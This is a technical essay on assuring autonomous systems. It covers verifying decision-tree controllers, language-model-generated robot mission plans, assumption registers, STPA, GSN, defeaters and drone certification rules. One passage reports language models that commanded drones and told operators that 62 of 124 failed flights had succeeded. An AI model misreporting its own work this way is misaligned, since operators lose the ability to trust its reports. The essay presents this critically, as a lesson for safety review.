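*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a system controlled by a decision tree stays in its safe region after it starts. The program takes a box containing all the permitted starting states and splits it at the tree's thresholds. It then moves each piece forward by one step and checks whether any piece has left the safe region. The pieces are slightly larger than necessary, so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result can be a false alarm.

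Six trees had nearly perfect scores, three of them made with VIPER. All six passed the ten-step check, but the program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of the VIPER trees failed from 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 starts would have about a 1-in-8,000 chance of including one of these, but a fleet that made a million starts a day would meet one roughly every eight days.

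VESPA's main advance is to trace each failure it finds back to earlier states, retrain the tree with half of the practice runs starting from those states, and check it again. The researchers compared this with the same cycle of retraining and checking from ordinary starting states. They also used a second exercise, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps.

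| | Before | Retrained from failures | Retrained from ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car: runs proved to succeed from every start | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

Repeated checking and retraining account for much of the improvement, and starting from the failures makes it larger and faster. The cart-pole score may have dropped because practice runs ended at 200 steps, while the score counts 500. The program proved no cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. This is a serious limitation because the task has only four measurements and a real vehicle has many more. The proofs also require exact equations for how the system moves, and a worn wheel could make them wrong.

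### What fidelity leaves out

*Fidelity* is the share of decisions on which a tree and its network agree. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, a tree with 99 percent fidelity differs from the network on 360 of them. These differences may not matter if they occur in quiet moments, but if they cluster in the few minutes when another aircraft is close, the tree is least reliable for the decisions an investigator needs it to explain.

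Bastani and colleagues construct an example to show how misleading a copy's agreement with the original network can be. In simplified form, the network steers an agent left along a corridor and through one turning to reach a prize. A copy that misses only the turning agrees with the network everywhere else but never reaches the prize. A controller that always steers right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but reaches a slightly smaller prize at the other end.

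In practice, how often a simple model agrees with its network can be a poor guide to how well it performs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple model that agreed with its network on 82.9 percent of decisions in the game Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree with 54.7 percent agreement outscored its network. For networks that predict numbers, Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that a simple copy can match the network closely but miss what made the network more accurate than simple models.

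Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry a safety result from trees back to networks. Their networks steer five simulated drones that exchange messages and look for three targets on a grid. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9 percent, and a program calculated that drones following them would collide in 0.3 percent of missions, against a limit of 1 percent. For the networks, they give a worst-case formula:

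network's collision risk ≤ tree's collision risk + number of steps × rate of disagreement.

With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the right-hand side is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the formula gives no useful limit here. It could show that the networks stay under the 1 percent limit only if the disagreement rate were below about 1 in 29,000.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this, and instead ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions, with a collision rate of 0.2 percent. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the simulations, and the proof about the trees adds little to it.

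They also found that about 68 percent of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7 percent within two grid squares of another drone, which they offer as the reason the safety results matched so well. But the 7 percent figure is reassuring only if the drones spend a fair amount of time that close together. If they spend 1 percent of their time there, the trees disagree with the networks on about 15 percent of those decisions. A reviewer should therefore ask for fidelity to be reported separately for the dangerous states.

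### Choosing the questions and the size

A tree can split only on the measurements that an analyst gives it. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees the drones' 14 raw measurements, fidelity was 78.2 percent. It rose to 97.9 percent after they designed 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in radio range. The choice of features also affects what the tree appears to reveal about the network. Suppose a network reacts to how fast another drone is approaching, but the analyst supplies only the distance. The tree will contain a rule about distance, and a reader will probably believe that the network follows it.

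The analyst also chooses the tree's depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path. Fidelity was 91.2 percent at depth 10 and 97.9 percent at depth 15, but each depth-15 tree had about 1,800 questions. A computer can check every path through such a tree, but few people could read it. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions, so somebody also has to choose the extracts.

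Analysts can shorten a tree by removing branches. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, made one tree 90 percent smaller while losing only 1 percent of the best possible performance. A reviewer should ask which situations account for that 1 percent. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the branches that the controller uses least, but warn that some rarely used branches are crucial, so they measure the average score after each cut and reject the cut if the score falls too far. This check protects branches that matter fairly often, but it could still allow the removal of one that prevents a crash in 12 of 100 million runs, because the average would hardly change.

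### Mission models written by language models

Language models can now turn a one-sentence instruction into a complete mission model. Many researchers have them write *behavior trees*, which organize a robot's actions with rules such as "do these in order" or "if this fails, try that".

Error rates vary widely with the task. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) reports that a small model succeeded on 90.38 percent of tasks without an example and 98.07 percent with one. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026) tested language models' plans for underwater vehicles, and only one model produced any plan that would have completed the harder of two inspections.

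Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, show which errors different checks can find. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, write programs for simulated drone missions that combined flying with sensing. On the first attempt, 17 of 50 programs (34 percent) succeeded. With checks on both the code and the simulated flight, and up to three rewrites, 44 of 50 (88 percent) did. The success rate was 44 percent with only the code checks and 56 percent with only the flight checks. The code checks caught commands that didn't exist and missing parts of the mission. The flight checks caught collisions, gaps in a search, and drones that found a target but didn't start tracking it.

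Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But in AeroEval a language model judges these flights against a written description of the surroundings, so both checks would miss a crane that nobody listed.

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, tested two language models on 110 simulated tasks and 14 with a real robot. Before a tree runs, their software checks that it uses only actions the robot has, with valid settings. Nearly every tree passed, but this check doesn't establish that the tree does what the user wanted. In one example, the user tells the robot to search the pantry and then the desk for snacks and, if it finds them, to pick them up and return to the dining room. The user doesn't say where the robot should go if it finds none. The researchers still counted a run without snacks as successful only if the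 robot ended in the dining room. This judgment is a sensible guess about what the user wants, but the software doesn't check for it and would accept a tree that left the robot at the desk.

A stricter approach is to compare the plan with a formal specification. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that does this for behavior trees, but somebody has to write the specification. In *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), one language model writes a farm robot's mission, a second independently writes the specification from the same instruction, and a model checker looks for conflicts between the two. The specification may also be wrong, so a person or a third model first looks at sample runs that satisfy it.

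In Zuzuárregui and Carpin's example, the robot measures the temperature at a tree, then takes a carbon dioxide reading if it is below 30°C and a thermal image if it isn't. The specification covers both cases but not a broken thermometer. The instruction doesn't mention one either, so both models can omit this case and the checker will find no conflict. Someone who knows the equipment might notice the gap in the sample runs, but the experiments used a language model as the judge.

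Like the logical checks on the Naval Postgraduate School's missions, these checks only compare documents, so they can expose an unstated assumption only by accident. A reviewer still has to look for missing branches and defaults. Writing down what a proof requires also helps. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proves that a rover will finish its mission if its planner is complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. The planner is a large general-purpose AI model, and nobody can prove that such a model is complete.

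A language model's report that a mission succeeded is poor evidence that it did. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), language models commanded drones directly, and 124 flights failed. The models told the operator that 62 of these had succeeded. In 23 of those cases, the false report could be traced to a true but ambiguous message, most often the word "success", which the software returned when it accepted a command, before the drone had moved. The question "Search successful?" is ambiguous in the same way.

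### Starting with a simple controller

Engineers can avoid having to check whether a tree matches a network by training the tree itself as the controller. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, with trees that averaged about 50 nodes. One tree controlled a character that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and it solved the task every time. When the researchers read the tree, they saw that it followed the wall and had no rule for finding the goal, which was always in the same corner. The character got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but nobody could have found the problem by reading their weights. The hidden assumption was that the goal never moves, and retraining with random positions removed it.

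Direct training can also make better use of a small tree. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT* that a tree that copies a complicated network may use its few splits on decisions that hardly affect the result.

The usual objection to simple controllers is that they perform worse. Marton and colleagues' tree matched the network's perfect score on cart-pole, but in a spacecraft-landing game the network scored 241, the directly trained tree −57, and two trees fitted to a network −150 and −197. Ringer and Tokic's fitted trees did badly on walking and running, even with up to 1,024 final actions, scoring 5,023 to the network's 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 to 3,917 on a two-legged walker.

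The score lost by replacing a network with a tree varies. In a version of the landing game with continuous controls, Ringer and Tokic cut a tree down to 32 final actions, and it scored 206, compared with about 262 for the network. The set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Marton and colleagues' result of −57 was due in good part to the training method. Kohler and colleagues found that small models almost always matched the network on simple control tasks but fell short on average on harder ones, and that no type of model was best on every task.

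It therefore makes sense to try a readable controller first and compare it with what the mission requires, which may be less than the network's best score. A survey drone that takes 5 percent longer may be acceptable if an engineer can check every rule it follows, but a walking robot that falls over is not. If no readable controller is good enough, the network has to remain the main controller and needs its own evidence, though a simple controller can still serve as a backup.

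## Recording assumptions and testing them before approval

A reviewer may find an assumption in an interview, a braking formula or a decision tree copied from a neural network. The assumption can affect the approval decision only if somebody words it so that evidence could prove it wrong, and the assumption register is used to record it in that form. Each entry needs eight fields: the statement, its source, who relies on it, the evidence, the consequence if it is false, a test, a monitor and an owner.

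### Two entries

Two invented systems serve as examples. A survey submarine searches a stretch of shipping channel for mines, and the harbor master reopens the channel if the submarine finds none. A driverless shuttle that can't find a way past an obstruction stops in the road and sends a question to a remote operator.

| Field | Submarine | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | An empty search means the area is clear. | A person answers within 30 seconds. |
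| Statement | Over sand or gravel, a two-pass search finds at least 95 percent of mines of the listed types. | At any hour, with up to 20 shuttles asking in the same minute, at least 99 percent of answers from trained operators arrive within 30 seconds of the question. |
| Source | The "no" branch of "search successful?" | The time limit in the stop-and-ask fallback |
| Who relies on it | The harbor master and ships' crews | Ambulance crews and other road users |
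| Evidence | Trials over sand, none over gravel | Six months of logs, with never more than 4 shuttles asking at once |
| Consequence if false | A ship may hit a mine. | A stopped shuttle may block an ambulance. |
| Test | Lay dummy mines on both kinds of seabed without telling the sonar team where they are. | Have 20 shuttles ask at once, unannounced, on a Sunday night. |
| Monitor | Record the seabed type and reject any search over mud. | Time every answer and alert a supervisor after 20 seconds. |
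| Owner | Head of the survey team | Control room manager |

The vague wording for the shuttle contains a number, so it looks more precise than it is. It doesn't specify who the person is, when timing starts or how often an answer may be late.

A reviewer can decide using the fuller statements. The submarine's evidence covers only sand, so the reviewer can accept the statement for sand and reject it for gravel until somebody runs the trials. The shuttle company can hold the drill or ask for approval of a fleet of four.

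Each entry should contain only one assumption. Whether the channel is "clear" also depends on how likely a mine was before the search, as the earlier calculation for Area A showed, so that probability needs its own entry and owner. Operators can also answer promptly but wrongly, as a remote agent did when advising a Waymo car about a school bus in Austin, so their accuracy needs an entry too.

A percentage in the statement also determines how many trials the test needs. A sonar that found exactly 95 percent of mines would find 59 in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), so finding 59 dummy mines without a miss is reasonable support for "at least 95 percent". To support "at least 99 percent" equally well, the shuttle company needs 299 on-time answers in a row. This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so on-time answers on 299 quiet afternoons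 would be poor evidence that answers will be on time during a power cut.

### Working back from an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds further assumptions by starting with a command that could cause harm. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and looks for reasons why each might occur. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

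1. The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
2. The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

In one of the handbook's examples, the unsafe control action is that an aircraft's autobrake (the controller) does not provide (the type) the brake command (the action) during the landing roll when the crew has armed the autobrake (the context), so the aircraft doesn't slow down enough (the hazard). The context must describe the aircraft's real condition. The analyst considers the computer's model of that condition later, because an error in the model is one possible cause of the unsafe action.

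The analyst then looks for four kinds of cause. The controller could fail or lose power. Its rules could be inadequate, for instance if they rely on an earlier brake command having worked. Another controller could send it an unsafe instruction. Or its model of the aircraft's state could be wrong, so that it still treats the aircraft as airborne after landing.

The last cause leads to a hidden assumption. The handbook suggests switches that close under the aircraft's weight as one way to detect a landing, which works only if a landed aircraft puts enough weight on its wheels. In 1993 an Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway in Warsaw with one main landing gear about nine seconds before the other. Its spoilers and reverse thrust did not deploy until the second gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. A useful register entry would state how soon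 after touchdown the switches close, including on a wet runway in a crosswind. The handbook lists some of its time limits as "TBD" (to be determined), and an assessor should check that a number has replaced each one.

An analyst using STPA considers the worst case and lists an unsafe command even if a backup exists or a pilot would probably correct it. Boeing, by contrast, counted on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction.

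The method doesn't guarantee a complete list of causes, and beginners can get stuck at the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for describing the causes, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Comparing the world with the machine's belief

Researchers at the University of York start from the machine's decisions. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, set out five steps:

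1. List the features of the surroundings that matter.
2. Find each decision and the options open to the machine.
3. Combine every option with what is true and what the machine believes.
4. Work out the result of each combination and pick out the hazardous ones.
5. Find ways to prevent them or limit the harm.

They applied the method to small robots that deliver packages in a university building. In one scenario, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. These are some of their results.

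| Is there a blind corner? | Does the robot believe there is? | It continues at the same speed | It stops and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Safe but inefficient |
| No | Yes | Safe, but only because of a planning bug | Possibly unsafe, because the stop is sudden |

One resulting requirement is for the building's management system to slow the robots near blind corners. This works for corners formed by walls, but not when someone leaves a bag against a desk and blocks the robot's view. The analysis therefore exposed the false assumption that the building's systems know about every blind corner. Osborne and colleagues added a requirement for the robot to detect temporary blind corners itself, for example by noticing that its depth camera can't see as far as usual.

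The method produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and 3 for the building. For comparison, the researchers carried out a full HAZOP, an established technique in which analysts apply words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to every step of a process. It ran to 834 lines and produced no further requirements for the robots. This result is promising, but it comes from one system in a building that its operators can largely control. The same researchers also did both analyses, and if their description of the building left out a feature, both analyses could have missed it.

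The York method saves time by skipping detailed study of outcomes rated as safe, so those ratings need checking. For example, someone hurrying around a blind corner could trip over a robot that has stopped there. The power cut in San Francisco is another reason for assessors to be wary of any analysis that treats stopping as merely inefficient.

### Putting assumptions into the argument

The assurance case has to show which safety claims depend on an assumption. Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part of an argument its own shape.

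| Element | Shape | Example for the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, meaning a claim | Rectangle | The channel is safe to reopen. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about the search and about the chance of a mine beforehand. |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The seabed is sand. |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody lays a mine after the search. |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the remaining risk is acceptable |
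| Solution, meaning evidence | Circle | The report on 59 dummy mines |

GSN doesn't require evidence for an assumption, so an author can misuse the oval marked A. The argument will look complete even if its weakest claim is in that oval. If evidence could settle the claim, the author should write it as a goal and supply the evidence. Otherwise the author should put the number of a register entry in the oval, so that a reviewer can find the assumption's owner and consequence.

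A formal proof also needs this kind of support, because it only compares one model with another. In an overview for SRI, a research institute in California, Rushby adds that the case has to show that the version in use is the one the engineers verified. The Naval Postgraduate School's contradictory test log is an example of why this is necessary.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made GSN patterns and an eight-stage process. The first three stages turn assumptions about the system's surroundings into requirements.

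In Stage 1, the developer has to define the operating domain in enough detail to expose important differences. "Doors" is too broad for an office robot whose laser sensor can't detect translucent ones, and "people" is too broad for a shuttle if children behave differently from adults. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyze. Experienced people from different backgrounds then review the scenarios, and the developer can compare the scenarios with records from machines in service. No list of scenarios will be complete for a city street. Rushby mentions hearing of a collection in which 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents and the other half required 5,287.

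In Stage 2, the developer looks for hazardous decisions in much the same way as Osborne and colleagues did. The stage's example table gives a more careful assessment of stopping, which it lists as a possible obstruction hazard when a robot meets an object in its path. The developer must also validate the list of hazards, for example through independent review by a suitably qualified person.

Stage 3 of SACE sets safety requirements, such as a safe following distance for a car. The developer must validate the braking rates and road friction assumed in setting that distance and document them in the assurance case.

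All this depends on a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE assumes that somebody has already supplied.

### When the machine leaves its domain

Stage 7 of SACE deals with operation outside the approved domain. A machine may leave that domain without recognizing it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, the rain becomes sleet and then snow, and the robot can't tell when it has crossed the boundary.

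Machines often have to detect the boundary indirectly. A car with a rainfall limit might rely on its automatic wipers switching to their rapid setting. SACE accepts this in its example because the wipers switch before the rain is heavy enough to reach the limit. The register should record this connection, since an engineer who later adjusts the wipers may not know that the driving software relies on them.

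The developer has to check what happens when the machine approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each of these four situations, the machine could make three kinds of error: recognize the boundary too early or too late, be wrong about where it is, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. That gives at least 12 checks. For example, a drone in gusty wind could keep switching between "inside" and "outside".

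The machine also needs a plan for when it is outside the conditions its decision model assumes. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather can't change it, and a drone blown out to sea shouldn't land as usual.

Plans often include handing control to a person, and the shuttle's 30 seconds may be too short for that. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilize a car's steering after taking over from automation. Thirty seconds might still be ample for answering a question, so the entry must specify whether the operator answers a question or takes control of the moving vehicle.

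SACE also points out that the engineers who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. The developer should therefore document and communicate the basis for the decision. The "who relies on it" field shows whom to tell.

### Validating assumptions in aircraft development

Aircraft developers have had a similar rule for years. ARP4754A, the aerospace industry's recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems, calls for them to validate their assumptions as well as their requirements. Validation means checking that a statement is right about the world, while verification means checking that a product meets its requirements.

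Rushby blames the 737 MAX crashes on failures in applying this guidance, not on software assurance. As far as he knows, the MCAS software did what its requirements specified. By his account, Boeing designed MCAS to activate only when the plane's angle to the airflow and the force of the maneuver were both high. Boeing later wanted it to work in gentler maneuvers and removed the force condition. A single faulty sensor could then activate it in routine flight.

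The assumption "MCAS activates only in extreme maneuvers" was therefore true of the first design but not the second. A register of assumptions can help prevent this kind of mistake if every design change triggers a search for the entries that depend on what changed. The owner of each entry must then confirm, reword or withdraw it. This works only if somebody recorded the assumption when it was so obviously true that it hardly seemed worth writing down.

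### Recording reasons for doubt

People who have spent months building an argument tend to notice evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, tries to counter this confirmation bias by having developers search for *defeaters*, recorded reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Developers can also build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. The finished case includes the doubts they answered, so a later reviewer can see what they considered.

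GSN shows assumptions as unsupported ovals, while Assurance 2.0 can include them as side claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes side claims as additional justifications or assumptions that support a step in the argument. A reviewer can challenge a side claim with a defeater, like any other claim.

For the channel search, one defeater might be "unless the mine lies under mud". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to handle such a defeater. The developer can defeat it, perhaps with a survey showing there is no mud, or mitigate it, perhaps by adding a sensor that detects buried metal. Or everyone concerned can accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so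 someone has to set that limit for each system, preferably before seeing the results.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each doubt, based on 16 criteria they drew from 46 papers and their own experience. The record shares some fields with an assumption register and also covers who raised the doubt, their expertise, and the risk remaining after mitigation. Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to test.

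A completed card can still contain weak reasoning. In the drone example, sensors disagree because of radar clutter or a partly hidden object, and the drone alternates between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it. The card's main remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which wouldn't reduce radar clutter. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a 2-second limit, with no explanation. A reviewer could spot both problems in minutes, which is a good reason to have the card.

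### Trying to break an assumption

The easiest test is to change the assumption on paper and check whether the safety claim still holds. Suppose intelligence analysts estimate a 2 percent chance that there is a mine in the channel, and the harbor master will reopen the channel if an empty search lowers that chance below 0.2 percent.

| Chance of a mine beforehand | Share of mines the search finds | Chance that a mine remains |
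|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 95 percent | 1 in 981 |
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 1 in 491 |
| 4 percent | 95 percent | 1 in 481 |
| 4 percent | 90 percent | 1 in 241 |

The claim fails if the sonar finds 90 percent of mines instead of 95, or if the chance of a mine before the sonar search is 4 percent instead of 2. The company may have spent months testing the sonar and taken the intelligence estimate from a single phone call, but the table shows that the estimate needs as much attention.

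For the shuttle, the assessor can extend the operator's delay from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, then assume the operator never answers. If the shuttle stays in the road, the claim that it won't block an ambulance soon fails. If it can reverse into a lay-by after 30 seconds, the claim depends much less on the operator. Redesigning the fallback may be easier than proving that an operator will always answer.

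Independent operators should then challenge the statements. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, the reviewers included the UK aviation regulator, air traffic service providers, aircraft manufacturers and helicopter pilots. They worked closely with the analysts throughout, which probably improved the analysis but made them less independent of it. SACE suggests that high-risk systems may need design reviewers from a different organization. Asking an operator for a situation in which a statement would be false also helps.

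The third test is to make the assumption false in a simulator. The survey team could place a simulated mine where the sonar misses it and see whether anything else in the process would stop a ship from sailing over the mine. The shuttle company could run a simulation in which every question goes unanswered. The simulation must include the other effects of the fault, and Boeing's test of MCAS left such effects out.

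A simulated vehicle can avoid an accident by luck even when its internal picture of its surroundings is wrong. Rushby therefore proposes comparing that picture with the simulated world that produced it. For example, testers would gradually obscure the lane markings until the two no longer matched. This would show how far testers can trust the assumption "the car knows where its lane is". Rushby calls his wider proposal for assuring such systems highly speculative.

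### How much do reviewers miss?

No study appears to measure what share of a system's missing assumptions reviewers find, although almost everyone relies on review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for an average of 16 years. All 19 used independent or peer review to gain confidence in a case, but the interviews don't show how well review works.

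STPA has more support, most of it from expert opinion. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on about 20 specialists from aviation authorities and NASA who learned the method and applied it to real systems. All who answered the relevant questions thought STPA was stronger at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation. The specialists also found real flaws that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked.

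The design's one real strength was that participants didn't know beforehand which problems had appeared in service. But the main findings don't include counts of the flaws each method found and missed, or of false alarms. Thomas also helped develop STPA. According to the report, good results usually require an experienced facilitator, so a company using only the handbook may do worse.

Researchers are also testing language models as reviewers. *CoDefeater* (2024) compared their suggestions with known defeaters, 103 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams and 20 for small drones. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), people scored the parts of 171 AI-generated defeaters as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. Models can easily produce doubts for people to consider. But agreement with a known list doesn't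 show how many doubts the list is missing, and a well-written doubt may not be important.

A company can estimate how many assumptions it has missed by having two people review the same mission model separately. Suppose one finds 12 assumptions, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's assumptions, so the second reviewer's 10 are roughly half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate holds only if the reviewers' omissions are independent and every assumption is equally easy to find.

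A more direct test is to remove some known assumptions from a document and count how many a fresh reviewer restores. Both exercises would be quick, and an authority would learn more from either than from a signature confirming that a review took place.

### Paperwork

Critics of assurance cases argue that they encourage people to collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case before the fire had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise.

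The incentives behind this are still common. In the 2024 interviews, 12 of the 19 practitioners gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for preparing a case. One recalled that the reason was at first "purely that the standard requires it", but had since come to see more value in preparing a case. Six wanted a document that people update as the system changes.

Long documents also make it hard for reviewers to disagree. A case can run to hundreds of pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers having to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument. Authors may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Software offers limited help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that existing tools mostly check structure, such as whether each claim leads to some evidence. Such a tool could approve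 an argument even if the documents attached to its claims were all irrelevant.

Recording defeaters and keeping registers can also become a formality. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people record easy doubts and leave out the serious ones to make the case look robust. Reviewers could miss the one assumption that matters in a 400-entry register as easily as in a 400-page report.

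These are good reasons to keep the register short and put the entries with the worst consequences first. Somebody outside the project should be able to add an entry, but only the reviewer should be able to close one. The company should keep records of rejected statements and failed tests. If every entry passed at the first attempt and nobody had to change a design, narrow a domain or reword a claim, the authority should ask how hard anyone tried to disprove the assumptions.

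## Choosing what to certify: the machine, the operator or both

A company with a good assumption register has named an owner for every entry, and the owners rarely all work in one place. Take the invented drone that carries blood between two hospitals. Its manufacturer owns the entries about motors and cameras. The delivery company owns the one about how quickly a dispatcher answers "Landing pad clear?", and nobody really owns the one about the farmer who finds the drone in his field. An authority has to decide how much of this its certificate should cover. It has five main options:

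1. Test the machine against fixed requirements.
2. Accept or reject an assurance case.
3. Examine the machine much as an examiner tests a person.
4. Divide the system into layers and certify each one differently.
5. Approve the company that runs the machine, and its staff, along with the machine.

The options differ mainly in where they put the embedded judgment and who is responsible if it is wrong. In practice, rules usually combine two or three of these options.

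### Fixed requirements for the machine

Fixed requirements settle the judgment early. A committee might decide that the drone's camera must detect a standing adult on the landing pad from 30 meters up in daylight. Any laboratory can run that test, and it is the same for every manufacturer. The manufacturer is responsible for meeting the requirement, but if the camera misses a nurse who is crouching, it is less clear who is responsible, because the committee finished its work years ago.

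Part 108, the planned US rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, would approve aircraft largely in this way. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 (FAA, 2025). The final text, which may differ from the proposal, was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Drones of up to 1,320 pounds would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry-agreed standards and set limits on their use, and the agency would then accept the design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the emphasis on automation and the move from individual waivers to a lasting framework, but its comments also ask for changes. NBAA (2025), which represents companies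 that fly business aircraft, objects that the process depends on standards nobody has defined yet. The objection is fair, because until the standards exist, nobody can tell how much they will leave to the manufacturer's judgment.

The proposal also uses fixed numbers to judge how many people a falling drone might hit. According to Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, flying within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people would put an operation in the fourth of five categories, which requires a full operating certificate. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that drone companies complained that this ignores fences, parachutes and control over who enters a site. Under this rule, a quarry with 120 workers in helmets counts the same as a playground with 120 children. An inspector can check compliance in minutes, but the rule leaves out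 a difference that a trained person would notice at once.

A requirement for a machine can also create a duty for someone the certificate doesn't cover. Drones currently have to keep out of the way of all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108 rules, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone operating under those rules, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the densest crowds. The drones would not be allowed to transmit on ADS-B, the system that crewed aircraft use to broadcast their positions, so the pilot of an old crop duster would have to spot the drone by eye. A pilot flying at 60 meters per second who first sees a hovering drone 500 meters ahead has about 8 seconds to avoid it.

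Ten aviation groups want drones to avoid every crewed aircraft in all airspace, according to AOPA's *Manned Aviation Statement of Alignment Regarding Part 108* (2025). The US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that existing technology doesn't support two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and that the FAA had not identified further steps towards it. The FAA reopened comments on the right-of-way rules in January 2026. If the FAA keeps those rules, "a pilot can see the drone in time" belongs in the assumption register, even though that pilot may know nothing about the drone company.

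### Approving an argument

With an assurance case, the developer decides what must be shown and the authority decides whether it is convinced. For the landing pad, the developer might argue that the camera finds crouching adults as well as standing ones, that the dispatcher checks with the ward, and that the drone descends slowly enough for someone to step away. This argument can include people and situations that no committee thought of. But it relies on an assessor who has less time than the developer and usually knows the system less well.

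The pending UN Regulation 185 on fully automated driving mainly takes this approach, relying more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally recognize one another's approvals, so one national authority's judgment of a safety case can affect roads in many countries. Mutual recognition saves manufacturers much repeated work, but it also gives them a reason to look for the least demanding assessor.

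Under the general test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles to guide decisions about which cars qualify. The principles are meant to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

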